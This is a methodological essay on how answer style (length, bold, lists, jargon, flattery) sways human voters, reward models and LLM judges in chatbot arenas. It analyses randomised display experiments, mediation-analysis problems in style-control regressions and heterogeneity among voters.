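If this holds more widely, it is a problem for Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which subtracts the average reward at each length. That average includes the reward for anything else long answers share, so the calibration may remove credit for clean writing as well as for length.

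### People and models judging the same pairs

RATE measures what reward models respond to, but not whether people respond the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to make pairs of answers for both reward models and people to judge. For each of five features, they took 100 questions, had GPT-4o exaggerate the feature in an answer, and then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena.

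For four of the features, the researchers recruited 300 paid participants each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Three people judged each pair and gave written reasons, and the majority decided. The questions about vagueness concerned language-processing research, so three of the researchers judged those answers themselves, which makes the vagueness result less independent. The model judges were four open reward models, all trained on the same data, and three LLM judges.

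The table shows how often people and reward models chose the version with the exaggerated feature. The last column comes from 2,500 comparisons in the reward models' training data and shows how often people chose the answer with the feature when only one of the two had it.

| Exaggerated feature | People, rewritten pairs | Reward models, rewritten pairs | People, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
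| Structure, mainly lists | about 90% | about 90% | 65.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 54.4% |

In the training data, people chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not. In the experiment, which kept the rest of the answer roughly the same, judges rejected the answer with jargon four times out of five. Perhaps the technical terms in ordinary answers come with expertise, and people were choosing the expertise. A reward model trained on such choices can easily learn to give higher scores for the terms themselves. The judges and questions also differed between the training data and the experiment, so the expertise explanation isn't certain.

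People also tended to prefer the shorter answer, although longer answers tend to win in arenas. The longer answer won in 33.7% of about 90 usable pairs (95% interval roughly 24% to 44%), so the preference for shorter answers is probably real for this set. It does not contradict the arena results, since an answer that a model has stretched on request is a poor substitute for one that is long because it contains more information.

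Preferences about length were weak, though. The study's agreement figures imply that all three judges gave the same verdict on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 42% for structure. Some of the disagreement between people and models is therefore noise in the human verdicts.

People chose the flattering answer about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often, but the LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. For vagueness, the reward models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs.

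Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure may favour the plain versions. They always exaggerated the feature first and removed it afterwards, so the plain version always had an extra rewrite. Reber and colleagues rewrite in both directions, so any polish from the second rewrite goes to the longer version for some answers and the shorter version for others. The extra rewrite in Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure could make plain answers look a little better to both people and reward models, but it would not easily explain why the two differ so much on the same pairs.

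The result for structure matters most for style control because people and reward models both strongly preferred lists for these short factual questions, so the reward models had no excess preference to correct. When the researchers trained them against structure anyway, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although a change of that size could be chance with so few pairs. The study's appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing flattery, probably by mistake, so it is somewhat unclear how the plain versions were made.

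### Why length is harder to isolate than bold

An example in the same study shows how difficult it is to change length alone. The short answer lists three benefits of regular exercise. The long version is wordy, but it also adds information by naming jogging and cycling, recommending at least 30 minutes a day and mentioning the stress hormone cortisol. The study's example for structure takes a different sentence, which says that exercise improves heart health, bones and mood, and puts those benefits into a numbered list without adding anything.

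Bold is easy to remove because software can strip it without changing a word, so nobody has to check whether the facts have changed. Headings are a little harder because removing only the markup leaves their words behind as odd fragments. Turning a list into prose requires writing connecting phrases, and code can become unreadable without its layout. An experiment on formatting should therefore treat these features separately, starting with bold.

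To test the effect of length, a researcher can either add words that carry no information or condense a long answer while keeping every fact, and both methods are imperfect. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) used the first in a randomised trial about reviews of scientific papers. Each participant saw either a review of 200 to 300 words or a uselessly elongated version of 600 to 850 words, and none of them knew that the trial was about length. This method isolates the effect of padding, but most long answers from a good model are not just padding. Condensing is closer to the practical question of whether a model should write less. However, someone has to compare the facts in the two versions, and the condensed answer may be harder to follow even if no facts are missing.

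A preference for a broader rewrite also cannot be attributed to any one feature, because it reflects everything that changed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. Readers tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but a substantial share preferred the originals.

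A researcher can also vary length and quality together to see whether one changes the effect of the other. In *Style vs Substance*, Liu, Kirshner and Lim (2025) had GPT rate product descriptions that were long or short and of high or low quality. Length raised ratings at both quality levels, but more for the low-quality descriptions. A regression with a single length coefficient misses this difference, so it would undercorrect for length where quality is poor. The result also conflicts with RATE's assumption that effects add up, at least for this judge. A test with human raters is needed to show whether people behave the same way.

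### A randomised trial with arena voters

None of these experiments tested people voting on answers to their own questions. In August 2024, Li and colleagues announced plans for randomised trials of length and markdown on Chatbot Arena. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges that the team's 2025 extension of style control to tone still relied on observational data. On 30 September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for arenas to vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. A brief search found no published trial of this kind on arena voters, though one may exist.

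The simplest design would leave the models alone and change only the display. After both models have answered, the site tosses a coin for each answer and shows it either as written or without its bold type. The analysis needs one extra term in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + δ(s_A − s_B)))

Here s is 1 for an answer shown as written and 0 for one shown without bold, and δ is the effect of bold on the log-odds. The formula looks like the one for style control, but here coin tosses determine the difference in bold, rather than what the models wrote. Quality cannot bias δ, because it is the same on average for both outcomes of the toss. The estimate should leave out answers that were written without bold, since the toss doesn't change them.

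An arena could run this experiment with its existing traffic. Suppose that between equally good models, the answer with bold beats the one without it 53% of the time. Detecting that effect with 80% probability takes about 2,200 votes in which only one answer has bold. Since the coin flips give both answers the same display half the time, the experiment takes about 4,400 votes in all.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose a more demanding test of whether bold helps voters who have little else to go on. If it does, its effect should be larger after a single question than in a longer conversation. If bold wins 53% of the votes after single questions and 51% in longer conversations, detecting the difference would take roughly 98,000 votes, because only about 11% of votes come from longer conversations. That is more than two thirds of the French votes in their study. Always showing one answer with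 bold and one without would halve the number of votes needed. They also suggest recording, with consent, how long visitors spend on each part of an answer and how they scroll, to find out whether bold guides their attention.

Seeing a formatted answer beside a plain one may make people more aware of formatting than they usually are. The site could check for this by showing some visitors two plain answers and others two formatted ones, then comparing how the two groups rank the models. This comparison also comes closest to showing how the models would rank if all of them wrote plain text, which is what a developer wants to know.

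Removing bold measures its effect in answers where a model used it, presumably often in sensible places. Adding bold to plain answers could have a different effect, and someone would have to decide which words to emphasise. Reber and colleagues make the same distinction for rewrites and found that the two effects can differ substantially. Removal is more relevant to correcting a leaderboard, because the aim is to find out how much models gain from the formatting they already use.

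The trial would measure how many votes bold text adds, but not whether readers chose the formatted answer because the layout helped them or merely because it impressed them. A smaller study could separate these reasons by planting factual errors in some of the answers, as Wu and Aji did, and showing each answer with and without formatting. If formatting helps people read, they should find more of the errors in the formatted versions, but if it only impresses them, the answers with errors should also get more votes when formatted.

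## When adjustment removes a genuine preference

AlpacaEval, Arena and Compar:IA all use regression to estimate how two models would compare if their answers were equally long or equally formatted. Length and formatting are part of each model's output, so they are mediators, part of how it wins or loses votes. Epidemiologists have worked out the conditions under which an analyst can safely hold a mediator fixed, but arena votes rarely meet them. When the conditions fail, the adjustment can remove credit a model earned by writing a better answer.

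### The comparison at equal style

VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, a guide for public-health researchers, defines the quantity that an analyst wants from these regressions, the controlled direct effect:

controlled direct effect = Y(a, m) − Y(a*, m)

Y(a, m) is the outcome if someone set the exposure to a and the mediator to m, and a* is the comparison exposure. In an arena, a and a* are two models, m is some fixed length and layout, and Y is how much voters like the answer. The definition describes an intervention that gives both answers the same style and changes nothing else about them. For an app that displays only plain text, m would be no formatting.

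A regression can estimate the effect under two conditions. The first is that it includes any factor that influences both which model answers and how people vote. Arenas largely meet this condition by drawing models at random. About 19% of Compar:IA's votes come from pairs visitors picked, but when Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the random pairs, the estimate for bold in their full regression hardly changed (from +11.0% to +12.4%).

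The regression also has to include any factor that influences both the style and the vote. Choosing the models at random doesn't remove this requirement, because the style isn't chosen at random. VanderWeele illustrates the danger of leaving out such a factor with a randomised trial of talking therapy for depression. After three months, the patients who had received therapy had fewer symptoms than the others, but more of them were taking antidepressants. A regression on therapy and antidepressants makes the drugs look harmful, almost certainly because the people who took them were in more difficult circumstances. The estimated direct effect of the therapy then exceeds its total effect, which VanderWeele calls nonsense.

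In an arena, the model itself produces most of the factors that affect both style and votes. For example, organising its material well leads a model to use headings and bold type, and also makes its answer more useful. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* calls a factor like this an intermediate confounder, because it lies between the exposure and the outcome. Ordinary regression cannot handle it. The style coefficient picks up the effect of organisation if the analyst leaves it out, but including it holds organisation equal too and removes an advantage that the model earned. VanderWeele points to other methods that can still work, such as reweighting the data, but they require measuring organisation.

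"Equal style" also doesn't specify how much style both answers should have. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that the controlled direct effect can vary with the level at which the analyst fixes the mediator. For example, model A might lead B by 0.4 in log-odds when both write briefly and trail by 0.4 when both write at length. Style control gives each model one score, so the estimated difference would fall between these values, depending on the answer lengths in the data.

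For similar reasons, subtracting an adjusted lead from a raw one doesn't always give the part of the lead due to style, which Li and colleagues hoped to capture. VanderWeele says that controlled direct effects generally can't be used to divide a total effect into parts. In logistic regression, adding a term can also enlarge the other coefficients even when it removes no confounding, just as a position term restores leads that position bias had shrunk. Arena's style coefficients are small, so this enlargement should be slight there.

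### Two worlds with the same votes

In an imaginary "bold world", voters respond to bold type itself, even though it doesn't help them as readers. In a second imaginary world, the "organisation world", they ignore bold and respond to good organisation, but the amount of bold in an answer is always proportional to how well organised it is. In both worlds, model A's answers usually have one more unit of bold than model B's, though the difference varies by prompt, and each extra unit is associated with a 0.6 increase in the log-odds of winning a vote.

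| | Bold world | Organisation world |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of votes when it has one unit more bold | 65% | 65% |
| A's share when both have the same amount | 50% | 50% |
| Style coefficient | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A's raw lead at its usual style | 104 points | 104 points |
| A's adjusted lead | 0 | 0 |
| A's lead if software removed all the bold | 0 | 104 points |

In both worlds the adjustment reduces A's lead from 104 points to zero. This is correct in the bold world, where A's only advantage was decoration, but in the organisation world it removes a real difference in quality. The last row is the controlled direct effect with bold held at zero, and the regression estimates it correctly only in the bold world.

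The analyst cannot tell from the votes which world they came from. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data fit more than one value of the effect, however much data there is. Their example is an LLM judge biased towards long answers, with no unbiased human labels to check it against. Collecting more of its judgments makes the biased estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Likewise, ten million more votes would only make the estimate of 0.6 for the style coefficient more precise.

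Zilinskas and colleagues split the French models into tiers by rating. One standard deviation more bold was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% higher odds among the highest-rated. This difference may fit both worlds. In the bold world, weak models may gain more from bold because they have little besides decoration to win votes with. In the organisation world, bold may be a better sign of organisation among weak models because their organisation varies more.

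Bold and good organisation don't always occur together in real answers, so a careful measure of organisation would help distinguish a preference for bold from a preference for organisation. An experiment that removes the bold from some answers would test directly whether raters prefer the bold itself.

### How much quality the adjustment removes

Most real votes probably come from somewhere between the two worlds. Suppose each unit of quality adds k to the log-odds of winning, each unit of style adds c by itself, and quality rises by r for each extra unit of style in a model's answers. A regression that measures style but not quality then gives approximately

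style coefficient = c + k × r

If model A's answers are on average better than B's by Q and more styled by S, then

raw lead = k × Q + c × S

adjusted lead = k × Q − k × r × S

The adjustment removes the effect of style itself, c × S, as intended. But it also removes k × r of credit for quality for every unit of style. The formulas are linear approximations and assume that quality rises with style at the same rate for every model.

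For example, let k = 1, c = 0.3 and r = 0.3. The style coefficient is again 0.6, half of it from style and half from quality. The table compares each of three models with the same plainly written rival.

| Model | Raw lead | Lead from quality alone | Adjusted lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better organised, with the usual bold | 104 points | 52 points | 0 |
| No better organised, with extra bold | 52 points | 0 | −52 points |
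| Better organised, without extra bold | 52 points | 52 points | 52 points |

Decoration raises the second model's position in the raw ranking. The adjusted ranking puts it below an equally good rival. Bold usually accompanies quality in other models' answers, so the regression's estimate of the effect of bold includes some of the effect of quality, and the adjustment subtracts for quality that this model never had. Only the model that organises its answers well without using more bold has the same, correct lead in both rankings.

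The makers of the first model could take advantage of this by stripping the bold from its answers. Voters would like the answers less, and the model's raw lead would fall from 104 to 52 points. But its adjusted lead would rise from zero to 52, provided that the change hardly affects the coefficient, which is estimated from the whole site. So an arena that adjusts to discourage decoration may also encourage developers to remove layout that readers find helpful. The formulas imply this incentive if k × r is above zero, but they aren't evidence that any developer has acted on it.

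Nobody seems to have measured r for arena answers. For length, r is probably high on questions where the longer answer is also the more complete one, and low or negative where models pad their answers. The harm also depends on S. A model with an ordinary style loses almost nothing, while one with an unusual style can lose or gain a lot.

### Style that stays in the score

Adjustment can also remove too little. Suppose A flatters its users and B doesn't, and flattery adds 0.3 to the log-odds that A wins, which is equivalent to 52 points. If the regression has no term for tone, as was the case with Arena's before Chen and colleagues extended it, A's adjusted score still includes all 52 points, unless flattery correlates with length or formatting.

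A French result suggests how much a model's score can reflect besides the measured style. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted their thirteen features with and without a separate score for each model. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning (44 rating points) without the model scores, but only 11.0% (18 points) with them. Much of the link between bold and winning therefore came from differences between models, since those that used more bold tended to win more in general. The adjustment removes only the smaller effect, so the rest stays in the scores. That remainder may be quality, which belongs in the scores, or some other habit of heavily formatting models that appeals to voters.

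Measuring a feature badly has a similar but milder effect to leaving it out of the adjustment. VanderWeele explains that random error in measuring a mediator usually makes its effect look too small and the direct effect too large. Suppose voters respond to how prominent the bold text looks, and a count of bold phrases is an unbiased but noisy measure of this, with half its variation due to error. In the bold world, the style coefficient would be about 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the adjustment would remove only 52 points of A's undeserved 104-point lead.

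A single regression can remove a genuine preference and leave a bias in place. For example, it might subtract 50 points that a model earned for being well organised and leave in 50 that it gained through flattery. The two errors would cancel, so the model's total score would look right. Developers who respond to the ranking would then make their models more flattering and less organised. This resembles the shift from length to confidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed when they penalised length in a reward model.

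### Voters who want different things

So far, every voter in these examples has the same tastes. The usual Bradley-Terry model with style terms also assumes this, since it applies one set of effects to everyone, as Fang and colleagues point out.

Suppose A and B write equally good answers, but A uses one unit more bold. Half the voters are scanning for a quick answer, and the bold adds 1.0 to A's log-odds of winning their votes. The other half want text to paste into an email, where the bold gets in the way, so it subtracts 0.4. A wins 73% of the votes from the scanners and 40% from the email writers, or 57% overall. The pooled style coefficient is 0.27, which describes neither group. The adjustment takes 46 points off A's rating for everybody, although bold raises that rating by 174 points among the scanners and lowers it by 69 among the email writers. Both groups have good reasons for their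 preferences, and a visitor from either group would learn more from a ranking based on that group's votes.

If the groups had equally strong and opposite tastes, the pooled coefficient would be zero even though bold text was deciding many votes. The same happens with position when voters lean towards opposite sides.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) is the most direct study of differences between arena voters. Gârbacea and colleagues analyzed an early public set of Chatbot Arena votes, using only the 115 of 13,383 users who had voted in at least 25 contests. They ranked up to 20 models for each user and compared each personal ranking with the global one, counting only models that the user had seen. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average rank correlation was 0.04, and for 57% of users it was below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single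 leaderboard misleads most users.

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because personal rankings based on so few votes are very noisy. The average user in the study had asked 59 different questions. Spread over 20 models, 59 votes give each model about six contests, and its score has a standard error of at least 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of, say, 120 points, and every user had *exactly* the same tastes, the expected correlation with the global ranking would be roughly

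120 / √(120² + 140²) = 0.65

For a user with 25 votes, the same calculation gives 0.48. Ties and uncertainty about the opponents' strength would lower both figures. So the Elo result of 0.43 is not far below what chance alone could produce if users agreed completely.

The Bradley-Terry result is lower than this explanation predicts, but it is calculated from the same votes as the Elo result, so the difference must come from the calculation. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that it fails on small samples. If a model won all of the few comparisons a user judged it in, no finite score fits best, and if some models were never compared with the others, even indirectly, they can't be placed on a common scale. Elo avoids both problems because it starts every model at 1000 and adjusts scores slightly after each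 vote.

They also tested whether the topics and wording of a user's questions could predict that user's ratings of the models. For 18 users left out of the training, the predictions had less error than guessing the average user's ratings, by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores. This probably reflects some real difference between users, although the researchers also used those 18 users to choose the predictor's design, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Users may also differ in what they ask rather than in what they like. Someone who asks mostly about history may favour a different model from someone who asks about code, even if both have the same taste in answers. The study's "style" is the style of the questions, and it doesn't estimate how each person responds to length or bold text.

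Other studies also find differences, but they don't isolate taste either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that arena voters did not appear to favour polite answers, while voters in the other datasets it compared did. But one of those datasets concentrates on questions about values, where politeness may matter more. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found no unified preference among people for creative and everyday requests in LMArena's data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where a single score per model fails to fit Arena's votes on similar models. It says differences between voters are one possible cause, but Arena's data can't separate them from effects within a single person's choice.

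Mixture models account for mixed populations by assuming that voters belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own scores, and estimating the groups and scores together. Fang and colleagues call these models "notoriously difficult to analyze". The regression that Hou and colleagues fitted to SciArena's votes is more manageable, but its effects vary with the models and the question, not with the voter. The French data do not allow an estimate for each voter because the public release has no user identifiers.

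### What should count

An experiment could show that bold type wins votes even when the words are unchanged, but not whether an arena's ranking should ignore that effect. If the bold led readers straight to the dose in a long answer about a medicine, they had a good reason to choose it, but not if the bold only made the answer look professional. Which causes of votes should count depends on the purpose of the ranking. Good organisation is a real quality, but a developer who feeds the answers into another program may have no use for it.

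Published adjustments often treat these two questions as one. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models using clinicians' preferences, describes its adjustment as a way to separate substance from "spurious presentation variations". Its style features include whether an answer contains citations. SciArena's voters, however, favored only citations that supported the text. Classing all citations as presentation assumes that they shouldn't count, before anyone has found out why the clinicians preferred answers that had them.

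The best reason to adjust is that style is easy to change. A developer can add bold, or double the length of the answers, with one sentence in the prompt, as AlpacaEval's tests showed. Users can write that sentence too, so they need a ranking only for what they can't get by asking, such as correct reasoning. A raw ranking also gives developers a reason to spend effort on appearance. Zilinskas and colleagues warn of this incentive, though they can't measure from their data how much quality might be lost. The argument that users can ask for the style they want holds better for bold than for length, because a weak model asked for more detail may not have any to give. It also doesn't apply to the many people who never ask for a different style and read what the model writes by default.

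Those people are the best reason not to adjust. The raw ranking shows which model's answers people chose in their original form, and it doesn't depend on a guess about r. It suits someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use, as long as people vote for what helps them. But people may not do so, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers showed when they rated long answers full of errors above short correct ones. Adjusting for length would at least have removed the advantage those answers got from their length.

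Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted rankings, which is useful because the two can bound a model's lead from quality alone. In each row of the earlier table of three models, that lead lies between the raw and the adjusted lead, or equals one of them. This holds whenever voters like the style feature, quality rises with it and the regression includes every style feature that matters. For a model with more of the feature than its rivals, the raw lead is then the upper limit on the lead from quality and the adjusted lead is the lower limit. If the limits are close, the dispute about style hardly matters for that model, but if they are far apart, readers cannot determine its rank from the votes alone. The limits fail if a feature like flattery is missing from the regression, because both leads may then be too high. They also fail where longer answers are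 worse.

*RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from users' votes, already reports both ratings and uses the adjusted one as its main rating. It also shows that the adjusted rating is uncertain. It estimated the length coefficient separately for two stages of voting and got 0.169 and 0.394; LMSYS published 0.249 in 2024. A model whose answers are one unit longer would lose 29 points under the first estimate and 68 under the second. The lower estimate's 95% interval includes zero and overlaps with the other, so the stages may not really differ, but readers should know how wide the range is.

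An arena could improve on both rankings by running a display experiment to estimate c, the effect of the bold itself, and subtracting c instead of the full coefficient, c + k × r. In the table of three models, this would give each model exactly the lead due to its quality. If the arena also found that bold helps readers, it could choose to subtract less than c, or nothing.

Until then, a site that publishes both rankings has to choose which one visitors see first. Neither choice is neutral, but most pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings. In the French data, the pairs whose order depends on the formatting adjustment account for 7,273 of 137,113 votes, or 5.3%.
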